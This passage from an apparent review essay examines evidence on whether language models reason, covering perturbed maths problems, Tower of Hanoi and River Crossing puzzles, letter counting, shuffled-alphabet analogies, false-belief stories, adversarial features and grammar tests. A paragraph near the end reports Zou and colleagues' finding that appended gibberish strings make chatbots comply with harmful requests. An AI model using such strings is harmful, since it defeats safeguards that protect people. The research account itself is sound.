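Critics object instead to what the added clauses say. People normally mention things for a reason, so a listener may sensibly assume that an odd detail matters. In one question, loaves cost $9 and muffins $3, and someone buys ten of each. The solver must find how much more the loaves cost than the muffins "if" the buyer plans to donate three loaves and two muffins. The intended answer is $60. OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini left out the donated items and answered $39, an understandable mistake. Other mistakes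 are harder to excuse. In another question, Liam buys school supplies at current prices, and the added detail is that prices were 10% lower last year. He should pay $291, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on LessWrong, describes a March 2026 retest with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released the questions with irrelevant clauses, so the testers had Claude Opus 4.6 write new clauses for 945 of the altered questions. GPT-5.5 then checked whether each clause was irrelevant and passed only 117. One of these mentioned a discount for buying at least 50 items in a question about a smaller purchase. One rejected clause said that three of a basketball player's baskets had turned out to be worth two points instead of three, which could well change the total.

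On the full set, scores fell about as much as in 2024. On the 117 audited questions, they fell by 0 to 2 points, too little to distinguish from no change. The GPT-4o result is the most informative because the testers used the version that was current in 2024. Its large drop must therefore have disappeared because of the choice of clauses, not because the model had improved.

The audit also has a weakness, because GPT-5.5 is itself a language model. If language models share a tendency to treat harmless details as important, it would have removed exactly the questions that expose this tendency. One of the rejected clauses said that an item had been on sale for €12 the month before, which few shoppers would mistake for today's price. Human judges, like those who checked the scenarios in CORE-100, would have been a better choice. With only 117 questions, the test could also have missed a drop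 of a few points, but it does show that not every unnecessary detail leads these models to a wrong answer.

Another result fits poorly with the idea that the models of 2024 only matched patterns. Mirzadeh and colleagues put eight solved versions of the same question in the prompt, all without the irrelevant clause. A model could have got the right answer just by copying the steps in these examples. The examples helped some weaker models considerably, but others still acted on the clause. Ivanova's group suggested that these models may be poor at matching patterns in a prompt. They also proposed telling models that some of the information might be irrelevant, which would help show whether a model had misread the task or couldn't do it.

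### Puzzles that get longer

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, turned to puzzles that they could make harder by adding pieces. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of discs on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. To move the largest disc, one must first move all the others out of the way, and afterwards move them all back on top of it. If M(n) is the smallest number of moves for n discs, then

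M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1

which works out as 2ⁿ − 1. Five discs take 31 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

In another puzzle, red and blue checkers swap sides on a narrow board by sliding and jumping. In a third, the player rearranges stacks of blocks. In the River Crossing puzzle, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.

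Shojaee and colleagues mainly compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with its ordinary counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. They collected 25 answers for each size of puzzle and allowed up to 64,000 tokens per answer. A program checked every move, and a single illegal move made the whole answer wrong.

On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models matched or outperformed the reasoning models. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles. Beyond a certain size, both kinds scored close to zero. Shortly before that point, the reasoning models began to write shorter chains of thought, even though they had plenty of tokens left.

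Shojaee and colleagues then put a solution method in the prompt for both the Tower of Hanoi and the checkers puzzle. The models only had to carry it out, but they failed at about the same puzzle sizes as before. The group took this as evidence that the models have trouble following logical steps as well as finding them, and suggested that current methods may face fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

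The checkers half of this experiment is weaker than it sounds, because the method in the prompt was a trial-and-error search, which tries every possible move and backs up after a dead end. A model following it still has to find the solution, which takes a great deal of work. The Tower of Hanoi prompt did contain a complete method for solving the puzzle, but that method is so common in programming textbooks that the models had probably learned it already.

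### Impossible crossings and answers that stop early

The first published reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a short comment written mostly by Claude Opus. Lawsen pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds only three people. Shojaee and colleagues had included such cases and marked every answer to them as a failure.

Lawsen attributed the models' failures on the Tower of Hanoi to the length of the answers. In another user's replication, a model wrote that the pattern continued and that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 discs, they nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens. He ran too few trials to calculate a precise success rate.

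The comment had mistakes too, which Lawsen corrected in a revised version. The first version assumed that a model had to write out the whole list of moves at every step of its reasoning, which would have used up the token limit at about seven discs. Commenters pointed out that models write the list only once. The first version also gave a figure of 5 tokens per move, while its formulas used 10. At 10 tokens per move, a 12-disc solution takes about 41,000 tokens and fits within the limit. Most models had failed well before 12 discs, so the limit could not explain their failures. Lawsen then argued that the models stop early because they misjudge how much room they have. In a later blog post, he said the comment had started as a joke.

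Shojaee and colleagues revised their paper in response, dropping the river crossings with six or more pairs and the towers with more than 12 discs. They maintained that their main findings stood, because the models made illegal moves long before they ran out of room. With eight discs, the first mistake typically came within the first 50 of the 255 moves. This is a good answer to Lawsen's main point, because stopping to save space would explain an unfinished list of moves but not a large disc placed on a small one. In River Crossing, most models already failed with three pairs, which need only 11 crossings.

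They also rejected the test in which models write a program, because programs for these puzzles are easy to find online and a model could have memorised one. They compared the puzzles to a mathematics exam, where the teacher already knows the answer and wants to see whether the student can work it out by hand. The comparison is fair, but if a memorised program is weak evidence about reasoning, so is a slip in carrying out a well-known recipe hundreds of times in a row. Writing the program shows that the model has the method available, and listing the moves tests how accurately the model can apply it.

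In July 2025, Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues published a replication, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, that supported each side on a different puzzle. They had models solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, which removed the need for one long answer, but the models still failed at around eight discs. When the researchers used only solvable cases of River Crossing, models solved puzzles with more than 100 pairs.

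That success is less impressive than it seems, because the number of pieces in a puzzle is a poor measure of its difficulty. With so many pairs, the puzzle is solvable only if the boat holds at least four people, and such a boat allows a simple routine. Two pairs cross, one of them brings the boat back, and that pair then crosses with the next. Every actor stays with the right agent throughout. The puzzle with three pairs and a boat for two is much shorter, but repeating one routine will not solve it, and it takes planning.

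### Small slips in a long answer

Some critics thought that the models knew what to do and merely slipped somewhere in a long list. The chance of a list without mistakes is the accuracy per move, multiplied by itself once for every move. With 15 discs there are 32,767 moves. A player who gets 99.99% of moves right, and never corrects a mistake, has this chance of a perfect run:

0.9999³²⁷⁶⁷ ≈ 0.04

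That is about 4%, although the player makes only one mistake in 10,000 moves. With eight discs, the same player would succeed 97% of the time.

The models failed at eight or nine discs, so they must have made mistakes much more often. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18% of the eight-disc puzzles and essentially none with nine. A constant accuracy of 99.3% per move would produce almost the same result, 17% with eight discs and 3% with nine. Each extra disc doubles the number of moves, so a constant error rate looks like a sudden collapse on a graph. The collapse alone is not evidence that the model reasons differently once a puzzle passes a certain size.

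Shojaee and colleagues replied with a test at temperature 0, which removes chance from the choice of tokens. DeepSeek-R1 then failed slightly earlier, at eight discs, so unlucky token choices cannot be the main cause. Slips are still a possible cause, because a network can give the highest probability to a wrong move.

Other results fit a steady slip rate less well. If the rate were steady, the first mistake should come no earlier in a longer puzzle. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 discs, though it got through more than 100 moves with ten. In River Crossing with three pairs, it typically went wrong around the fourth crossing. Occasional slips don't explain why a model that can make 100 correct moves in one puzzle fails so soon in another. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that the models had seen few River Crossing puzzles of this size because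 they are rare online. If so, the models depend on familiar material more than a general problem-solver should, at least when they have to write out every move themselves.

None of this settles whether the models' errors are humanlike, because Shojaee and colleagues did not give the puzzles to people. A person would also find it hard to write out 255 moves without pegs or discs to look at.

### Familiar puzzles with new answers

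Longer puzzles test whether a model can keep applying a method, while other altered puzzles test whether it stops using a familiar method that no longer applies. For example, a farmer has to take a goat across a river in a boat that holds them both, which requires only one crossing. But the question resembles the old puzzle about a wolf, a goat and a cabbage, and a model that relies on the memorised solution may answer with several crossings.

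*Phantom Recall* (2025) is a benchmark of 25 well-known logic puzzles and 149 altered versions. Eleven leading models solved the originals almost perfectly but did much worse on the altered versions, on which people did better than the models. The models often confidently gave the original puzzle's solution, with reasons that no longer fitted, and the benchmark is named after this mistake.

These failures are more revealing than most of the drops in GSM-Symbolic. A memorised procedure for a school problem still gives the right answer when the numbers change, so a correct answer there does not distinguish memory from reasoning. In an altered puzzle, the memorised solution is wrong, so a model that gives it appears to have recalled it rather than worked from the new conditions. The model may instead have treated the change as a typing error and answered the original puzzle. Asking it to restate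 the conditions before it answers would help to separate these explanations, because a model that restates them correctly and still gives the old solution has not simply misread the question.

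## Inputs that people and models handle differently

The same question can reach a person and a language model in different forms. Someone who reads "strawberry" sees ten letters, while a model receives a few numbers that stand for pieces of the word. If the model gets a question about the letters wrong, the form of the input may be the cause. Other inputs mean nothing to people but still change what a model does.

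### Letters inside tokens

In 2024, asking how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry" was a popular way to catch out a chatbot. *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) reports that most models answered two instead of three. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) gives "str", "aw" and "berry" as a typical division of the word into tokens. The model receives only a number for each token, so to count the letters it must have learned each token's spelling from other text. Grzankowski and colleagues therefore compare the failure to a limit of perception. Someone who had only heard the word, and was unsure of its spelling, would have a similar problem.

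Researchers disagree about how much tokens explain models' errors in counting letters. *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) argues that a network as deep as GPT-4 should be able to count to ten, so its mistakes on short words probably come from not knowing their letters. Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?*, blame the counting itself, because most errors involved letters that occur more than once in a word. But as they acknowledge, a model would make the same errors if it knew that "berry" contains an r but not that it contains two.

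*LLM The Genius Paradox* (2024) describes a more direct test, in which models received each letter as a separate token and still miscounted. This is evidence against the simplest version of the perceptual explanation, although models seldom see words split this way in training, and the unfamiliar format may have caused errors of its own. Models also store some information about spelling. Itay Itzhak and Omer Levy found in 2022 that the lists of numbers GPT-2 stores for its tokens contain enough information to spell up to a third of those tokens.

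Writing the word out letter by letter helps much more. In the *Primer*, GPT-4 correctly counted the r's in "strawberry" after first listing its letters, because each letter then appeared as separate text. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) reports a larger test of six models, which included invented words that no model could have memorised. Accuracy was 80.3% without reasoning and 99.3% with a lot of reasoning. On the hardest item, counting the w's in "waspbewwy", accuracy rose from 53% to 97%. Two Claude models made no mistakes in either condition.

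A miscount is therefore fairly good evidence that a model does not process words as a reader does, but weak evidence that it cannot reason. The comparison with perception is incomplete, though, because a person who couldn't make out the letters would normally say so or look again, whereas the chatbots of 2024 confidently answered "two".

### Analogies in a shuffled alphabet

A similar excuse is central to a dispute about reasoning by analogy. If a b c d changes to a b c e, what does i j k l change to? Most people answer i j k m. The answer i j k e also follows a rule, "replace the last letter with e", but researchers usually mark only the answer people prefer as correct. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) gave such problems, along with number grids and other analogies, to GPT-3 and to university students. GPT-3 matched or outscored the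 students in most settings, and the researchers concluded that it had acquired an ability to solve new analogy problems without training on them.

Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, suspected that GPT-3 was repeating familiar sequences, so they used an invented alphabet that included k w b f z t n and, later, q a h v g m u.

Suppose that, in a reordered alphabet, q a h v changes to q a h m. What does k w b f change to? In this alphabet m comes two places after v, so f must change to the letter two places after it, which is t, and the answer is k w b t. The rule is hardly more complicated than before, but the solver has to look up the order of the letters, and GPT-3 did badly.

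*Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) varied the alphabet more systematically, reordering 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters or replacing the letters with symbols. People got about 75% of the problems right, and their accuracy hardly depended on the alphabet. GPT-3 averaged 49% and GPT-4 45%, and both did worse as the alphabets became less familiar.

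The models also made different errors from people on these problems. In a sample of wrong answers, 39% of people's errors followed some other valid rule, compared with 22% of GPT-4's and 6% of GPT-3's. The models sometimes added two letters instead of one or went back to the ordinary alphabet, which very few people did.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, attributed the drop to difficulty counting positions in the alphabet. They tested this with a version of GPT-4 that could write and run programs. It used programs to find the positions of letters without being told to, and did about as well as people. In the paper as published in 2025, Webb and colleagues report that GPT-4 alone got 21.7% right, and that the model with programs got 22.5% when told not to use them, so the improvement must have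 come from the programs.

One group of failures supports their explanation particularly well. GPT-4 could run programs, but it got nine out of ten problems wrong when they involved extending a sequence by a step of two. In those nine, it wrongly assumed a step of one instead of using a program to find the step size. It used a program on the tenth and got it right. Overall results were nearly the same with a second invented alphabet, so memorised answers are an unlikely explanation.

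Webb and colleagues also found that 38% of GPT-4's remaining errors followed a valid alternative rule, close to the 39% Lewis and Mitchell found for people. This similarity is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two teams used different sets of problems. In the 2024 version, where the figure was 46%, all but one of these errors came from two of the six problem types.

### What would settle the dispute

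The two sets of results are compatible. Lewis and Mitchell showed that GPT-3 and GPT-4, when answering immediately, did not cope with new alphabets as people do. Webb and colleagues showed that GPT-4 could find and apply the rule once it had a reliable way to look up positions. The two groups disagree about whether looking up positions is an auxiliary demand or part of the analogy.

Each side has a check that seems to support it. When Lewis and Mitchell asked GPT-4 which letter came next in a shuffled alphabet, it was right at least 99% of the time. When Webb and colleagues asked it for the distance between two letters no more than two places apart, it was right only 10.8% of the time, which is worse than random guessing among the possible distances. To name the next letter, a model only has to find the given letter and copy the one after it, but to solve the analogy it must first notice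 how far the letter has moved. A critic could reply that noticing this is what it means to see the analogy, in which case the program did some of the reasoning.

Millière and Rathkopf side with Webb's group. They accept that people must also keep track of steps through the alphabet, but point out that people can look back at it. The model also has the alphabet in its prompt, so the difference lies in how well it can use it. A direct test would be to print a number beside each letter. If a model then solved the problems without a program, the obstacle was finding each letter's position. If it still failed, the analogy itself would more likely be the cause. Researchers could also test how much people depend on seeing the alphabet by removing it from the screen before they solve the problems.

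Webb and colleagues accept that people do not write programs to count letters, so a model's success with a program is not evidence of a humanlike mechanism. Treating that difference as proof that the model cannot reason by analogy would be what Millière and Rathkopf call mechanistic chauvinism.

### Children, symbols and moved blanks

In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?*, Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2026) gave short letter-string problems to 42 children aged seven to nine, 62 adults and four models. They repeated the problems with Greek letters and then with an invented list of keyboard symbols. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

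| | Latin letters | Greek letters | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88 | 91 | 89 |
| Children | 62 | 66 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 63 | 48 |
| Claude 3.5 | 68 | 62 | 46 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79 | 74 | 27 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60 | 39 | 14 |

GPT-4o did much better than the children with Latin letters and much worse with symbols. Stevenson and colleagues then tested each rule separately. All four models could repeat a symbol, which doesn't require knowing the order of the list, but had trouble moving two places forward or any distance back. That fits the lookup explanation. Claude 3.5's results fit it less well, because its analogy score still fell even though it could name neighbouring symbols about as accurately as neighbouring letters. The models could write at most ten tokens, too few to write out any working, so the study measured only their immediate answers.

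A second study by Lewis and Mitchell, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), provides better evidence that counting is not the whole explanation. It used number grids like those Webb's group had designed, in which the solver finds the pattern and fills in the empty bottom-right cell. A simple grid has three 2s in the first row, three 5s in the second, and two 6s and a blank in the third. When the blank was in a different cell, GPT-4's accuracy dropped from 81% to 48%, while people's went from 72% to 77%. Replacing the digits with symbols made little difference to either.

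These grids contain no shuffled alphabet, and GPT-4 correctly located the blank in all nine checks on a simple grid. One possible explanation is that a blank in the last cell turns the problem into continuing a text, which pretraining teaches. Lewis and Mitchell again allowed no written working. They also found that people do poorly on some analogies, getting 26% right, compared with GPT-4's 20%, on letter strings with three added complications, such as reversed order and irrelevant letters.

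Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning*, avoided alphabetical order by pairing words with symbols. In one problem, "square" goes with C C C, "rectangle" with c c c and "circle" with C C, and the solver has to work out that "oval" goes with c c. The best models matched people in several conditions, but changing the order of the examples, or adding an irrelevant one about a pillow, affected the models more than people. These results are good evidence both that models could draw some new analogies and that they did not do it quite as people do.

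### Altered stories about what someone believes

Psychologists use stories about a mistaken character to test whether children understand other people's beliefs. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and cannot see inside it. A child who understands Sam's position will say that Sam expects chocolate. In early 2023, Michal Kosinski reported that a version of GPT-3 solved most of these problems. He suggested that theory of mind, the ability to track what others think and want, might have emerged in language models.

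Tomer Ullman responded within weeks by changing small details of the stories. In one version the bag was transparent, so Sam could see the popcorn, but the model still predicted that Sam expected chocolate. It also failed when Sam couldn't read the label. Ullman argued that such failures should outweigh a good average score, since a system that relied on the label without working out what Sam believed would do well on the standard stories.

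His changes resemble the altered puzzles in *Phantom Recall* because they make the familiar answer wrong. They also require an extra inference, that Sam knows what is in the bag because it is transparent. Zhiqiang Pi and colleagues tested this in 2024 by stating that inference in the story. They concluded that models often failed because they did not connect seeing through a container with recognising its contents, which would be a gap in common sense rather than in reasoning about beliefs. However, once a story states that Sam recognises the popcorn, the model has little left to infer about his beliefs.

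Kosinski's final version, published in 2024, used a stricter test. Each task combined a story about a false belief with three matched stories in which the character was not mistaken, plus reversed versions of all four. To solve a task, a model had to get all eight right. The GPT-3 model that had done so well in 2023 solved 20% of the tasks, which justified Ullman's suspicion of the original scores. GPT-4 solved 75%, about as many as six-year-olds in earlier studies. James Strachan and colleagues reported in 2024 that GPT-4 did as well as people on false beliefs but was worse at recognising tactless remarks. Ullman's examples remain good evidence about the model he tested, but they no longer describe how well the best models handle this kind of story.

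### Words as digits and text in reverse

People find it hard to ignore the meaning of a word. In the Stroop test, they are slower to name the ink colour when the word "red" is printed in blue. In *Semantic Deception*, de Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues (2025) gave language models a similar test by replacing digits with words. In one prompt, "what" stood for 3, "is" for 4, "the" for 8, "capital" for 2, "of" for 5 and "France" for the plus sign. The sum 34825 + 6071 then read "what is the capital of France , answer in one word", and the correct answer was 40896 rather than Paris.

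Each model did five such sums ten times at each level of difficulty. GPT-4o got 94% right when meaningless strings replaced the digits, but only 40% when the replacements were words that formed a question like the one about France. The scores of two reasoning models also fell, DeepSeek-R1's from 96% to 40% and OpenAI o1's only from 100% to 94%. The published figures for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 are identical at four of the five levels, so one set may be a copying mistake.

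De Leeuw and colleagues conclude that language models have no genuine reasoning capacities. That is hard to reconcile with their own results for o1, which translated and added correctly nearly every time. The other models' drop in performance does show that meaning interfered with a task where it should have been irrelevant. It is unclear whether this makes them unlike people, because the researchers tested no people. People might well be slower or less accurate on the same sums.

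A study by Xiaoliang Luo, Michael Ramscar and Bradley Love (2024) is more relevant to how models learn. They trained small transformers on neuroscience papers, some on normal text and some on text with its characters in reverse order. The models then had to distinguish the real summary of an experiment from one with altered results. Those trained on reversed text did as well as those trained on normal text, and both did better than human experts.

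Few people could learn neuroscience from text printed backwards, but the transformers tested by Luo and colleagues scored equally well whether they learned from forward or reversed text. The researchers reasonably warn against taking a transformer's success with language as evidence that it processes language as people do. However, reversal removes much less information than it appears to, because it preserves every letter and keeps neighbouring words together. Word order also affects how easily transformers learn. Julie Kallini and colleagues found in the same year that GPT-2 models learned English more easily than artificial languages made by scrambling it. The equal scores therefore suggest a very general learning method, but they don't show which features the models used to choose the right summary, or whether they reasoned about the experiments.

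### Features that people do not use

Research on images offers a more direct way to find out whether such features carry real information. A tiny change to the pixels of a photograph can make an image classifier call a dog a cat, although a person sees no difference. Many researchers took these adversarial images as proof that the classifiers had learned nothing sensible. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues challenged that view in 2019 with an experiment in three steps:

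1. They altered training pictures very slightly so that a classifier put them in a different category, chosen at random. They then gave each picture that category as its label, so a picture that still looked like a dog might now have the label "cat".
2. They trained a new classifier on these pictures, most of which would look mislabelled to a person.
3. They tested it on ordinary, unaltered pictures with the correct labels.

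The new classifier got 63% right on a test with ten categories, where guessing would give 10%. It could not have learned to recognise cats from the visible dog, so it must have learned from the tiny patterns added in the first step. Those patterns evidently also occur in ordinary pictures of cats and help to identify them. The classifiers had learned real features of the pictures that people do not use.

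The philosopher Cameron Buckner argued in 2020 that such patterns need further study before anyone dismisses or trusts them. Some may be by-products of how the system processes an image, like lens flare in a camera. These by-products can mislead, but they can also inform someone who knows how they arise. On this view, a system that relies on a feature people cannot see is not necessarily making a mistake.

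These patterns can also influence people. Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues showed in 2018 that adversarial images made people choose the wrong category more often when the images appeared for less than a tenth of a second. Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit in 2023. They showed people two copies of a picture, for example of a vase, with one altered so that a classifier would label it a cat, and asked which looked more like a cat. People chose the altered copy slightly more often than chance, even when the changes were almost invisible. People and classifiers therefore differ partly in how strongly these changes affect them, since a change that reverses a classifier's answer has only a small effect on people's choices.

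This argument applies only partly to text. A pixel can change imperceptibly, but a replaced word is visible. The closest equivalent is a character that looks the same on screen but has a different code, such as a Cyrillic "а" in an English word. It can confuse a model by changing the tokens, but that is a quirk of how computers store text, much like the trouble with "strawberry", and doesn't show that the model has found a useful pattern.

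In 2019, Eric Wallace and colleagues tested models that judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. On pairs where the second sentence did follow from the first, adding a single word, such as "nobody", to the start of the second cut accuracy from about 90% to below 1%. Sentences with "nobody" were usually contradictions in the training data, so the word did help predict the answer there. But the pattern came from the habits of the people who wrote the examples, and it would be of little use elsewhere.

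Strings that look like gibberish are harder to interpret. Andy Zou and colleagues showed in 2023 that adding certain strings to a harmful request made chatbots comply, and that strings found with open models often worked on commercial ones too. Several models evidently shared a sensitivity that people lack, but this doesn't show that the strings contain features useful for understanding ordinary text. Researchers could test this by adapting the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues. They would use such strings to change how a model classifies sentences, train a new model on those sentences with the changed labels, and test it on ordinary text. A score well above chance would mean that the strings carry real information about language.

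## The same problems given to people and models

Several of the tests described so far had no human participants, so they could not show whether people would make the same mistakes. Where researchers did ask people, the answers were sometimes worse than one might expect. More than a quarter of the people surveyed about the car wash chose to walk, and on the hardest letter-string analogies people did only slightly better than GPT-4. Giving people and models the same problems is the most direct way to find out whether their errors are alike, but it works only if both also get comparable instructions, practice and ways of answering. Early studies did not always ensure that.

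### Nested sentences

In the sentence "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red", one clause sits inside another. The outer verb, "are", must agree with "keys", and the inner verb, "holds", with "man". Many linguists regard the ability to handle such nesting as central to human language.

Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, tested four sizes of GPT-2 by comparing the probabilities that each gave to the right and wrong forms of the verb. The largest model made almost no mistakes on sentences without the phrase "near the cabinet". When the phrase was added, all four models did worse than chance on the inner verb, which goes with "man", in one condition, where "man" was singular and the other two nouns were plural. After "The keys that the man near the cabinets", they tended to give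 "hold" a higher probability than "holds". They still did better than chance on the outer verb, which goes with "keys", although it is further from its noun.

The human results in the comparison came from an earlier experiment in Italian, reported in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020). People also made more mistakes on the inner verb than on the outer one, so the pattern of difficulty was partly the same, but people stayed above chance.

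However, the people had received instructions, examples and feedback, while the models had to continue each sentence without any preparation. Millière and Rathkopf report that Andrew Lampinen corrected this in 2023 by putting a few example sentences before each test item. With these, a larger model called Chinchilla did better than people even on the hardest sentences, and it still did well on sentences with deeper nesting than any in the human experiment. According to Millière, Lampinen also re-examined the human data and found that people were close to chance on the first few difficult sentences they met, even after their training.

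Chinchilla's size may have contributed to its success along with the examples. But size alone is an unlikely explanation, because the even larger GPT-3 also failed to beat chance in the difficult condition without examples. The examples may have taught Chinchilla the task instead of revealing what it already knew, but the same could be said of the training that people received. Once both had some practice, the test no longer supported the claim that people, but not transformers, can handle this kind of nesting.

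### Asking for a judgment or measuring a probability

A second dispute about grammar concerned how the models had to answer. In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) asked ChatGPT and two versions of GPT-3, davinci2 and davinci3, whether each of 80 sentences was grammatically correct. Half the sentences were ungrammatical, and each model was asked about every sentence ten times. One ungrammatical sentence, slightly shortened here, was "The trophy that the athlete who the restaurant had hired was stolen later". It lacks a verb for what the athlete did with the trophy.

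The models were right 57% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and they answered "yes" to 75% of the questions. Davinci3 answered "yes" 89% of the time and was right 56% of the time, which implies that it accepted about 95% of the grammatical sentences and rejected only about 17% of the others. It would therefore have scored very well on a test with only grammatical sentences.

Eighty native speakers did much better than the models on the ungrammatical sentences. Their answers also varied less and became more accurate with repetition. The design may have widened the gap. Each person saw only ten sentences, all on one point of grammar, and could compare them. The models ran at their default settings, so some of the variation in their answers may have come from random token selection.

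Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, measured probabilities instead. They paired each sentence with one that differed only in the point of grammar being tested, then checked which one the model gave a higher probability. The models were now right nearly every time, except on nested sentences like the one about the trophy, where people were right only 47% of the time.

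The probabilities from davinci2 also correlated with people's judgments of individual sentences, at 0.74 (1 would be a perfect match). The less probable a sentence was relative to its counterpart, the more people rejected it. So davinci2 had learned a good deal about which sentences people accept, yet it had been right only 59% of the time when Dentella and colleagues asked it about them.

Hu and colleagues also questioned the answer key. Dentella and colleagues had marked "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical, but 43% of participants accepted sentences of this kind. That looks more like a difference between speakers than inattention.

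In *Reply to Hu et al*, Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) objected that this method replaced judgments of single sentences with comparisons between two. The objection is fair, because the human participants had judged each sentence by itself, and someone can prefer one sentence to another without knowing whether either is grammatical.

Another of Hu and colleagues' tests avoided the problem by giving models exactly the question people had seen, including the instruction to answer C for correct or N for not correct. Davinci2 and davinci3 remained near chance, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 scored higher than people. Dentella and colleagues were right that the older models could not reliably judge grammar when asked, but their result did not hold for the newer ones.

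Hu and Frank, who compared the two methods in 13 models, also tested OLMo, a model with 7 billion parameters, at ten stages of its training. On analogies and word prediction, the less demanding test showed the model's ability earlier. Whether a half-trained model is judged to have the ability therefore depends partly on the test. Comparing models with people is harder still, because researchers can't directly measure the probabilities in a person's mind. Hu and Frank suggest that the nearest equivalent for word prediction might be how quickly someone reacts to a word.

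The same linguists, joined by Marcus and others, then used questions that require no knowledge of grammatical terms. In *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning* (Dentella, Günther and colleagues, 2023), 400 people and seven models answered questions about short texts. For example, if John deceived Mary, and Lucy was deceived by Mary, did Mary deceive Lucy? People mostly answered correctly, but the models as a group did no better than chance.

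The models behind that average differed widely: GPT-4 was right 83% of the time, and Google's Bard did worse than chance. Dentella and colleagues anticipated this point, noting that 51 people made no mistakes, so the best people still beat the best model. But the other 349 of the 400 people made at least one mistake, and nobody would conclude that they don't understand English. The typical person is a better standard than the best one, and most models of that time fell well short of it.

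### Belief and logic

People reason more accurately when logic leads to something they already believe, which psychologists call a content effect. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) illustrate it with two arguments in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*. Many people accept the argument that all students read, and some people who read also write essays, so some students write essays. Far fewer accept the argument that all students read, and some people who read are professors, so some students are professors.

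Both arguments have the same form, and neither is valid. All students could read, and some people who read could be professors, without any student being a professor. The argument about essays has the same flaw, but people are less likely to look for it because the conclusion is true. In an earlier experiment that Lampinen and colleagues cite, participants accepted invalid arguments 90% of the time when the conclusion was believable.

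The other main test was a puzzle that Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The solver has to say which cards one must turn over to find out whether the rule is true.

- D must be turned, because anything but a 3 on the back would break the rule.
- F can stay, because the rule does not mention cards with an F.
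- 3 can stay too. The rule allows a 3 to have any letter on its back.
- 7 must be turned, because a D on the back would break the rule.

Most people choose D, but many more choose 3 than 7. They do much better when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, and the cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16. The beer drinker and the 16-year-old are then the obvious ones to check, although the logic has not changed.

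Lampinen and colleagues wrote new arguments and new versions of the card puzzle, and gave them to people and to five models, including Chinchilla and GPT-3.5. On the arguments, belief affected people and all five models, and the main mistake for both was accepting a conclusion because it was plausible. The individual arguments that people found hard also tended to be hard for the models. On the card puzzle, people did no better than chance overall, and the models generally did better than people. Realistic rules clearly helped people and three of the models, but the evidence that they helped the other two was weaker.

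A third task was so easy that people and models both did well. It asked, for example, what follows if puddles are bigger than seas. Belief had no significant effect on accuracy in people or in any model. People and models therefore both made errors based on belief on harder problems and avoided them on easier ones.

The models in that study are now old. In *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models*, later versions of Claude and Gemini solved a modified card puzzle almost perfectly in English, Hebrew and Russian, which made their answers less like people's. ChatGPT was right 84.5% of the time in English but only 45.3% in Russian. People's difficulty with the puzzle also suggests that failing a problem doesn't necessarily mean lacking the ability to reason. Lampinen and colleagues mention research in which even academic mathematicians, who can certainly reason,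 solved fewer than half of the abstract versions.

### Do stronger models make more human mistakes?

Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, studied only the kinds of mistakes models make. They started from this card problem: Either Mary has an ace and another player has a king, or John has a queen and another player has a jack. Sally has a king. Does it follow that Mary has an ace?

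Mary doesn't have to have the ace, because John could have the queen, someone else the jack, and Sally a king as well. But in earlier data 60% of people answered that Mary must have it. According to the erotetic theory of reasoning, this is because people treat the first statement as a question with two possible answers and use new information to choose between them. Sally's king matches the first answer, so they keep that answer and drop the second too soon.

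A computer program can calculate, for any set of premises, which conclusion the theory predicts people will draw. Richardson and colleagues used the program to produce 383 problems on which the theory predicts a mistake. They phrased the problems in terms of invented things, such as an alchemist's substances, and asked 38 models what, if anything, followed.

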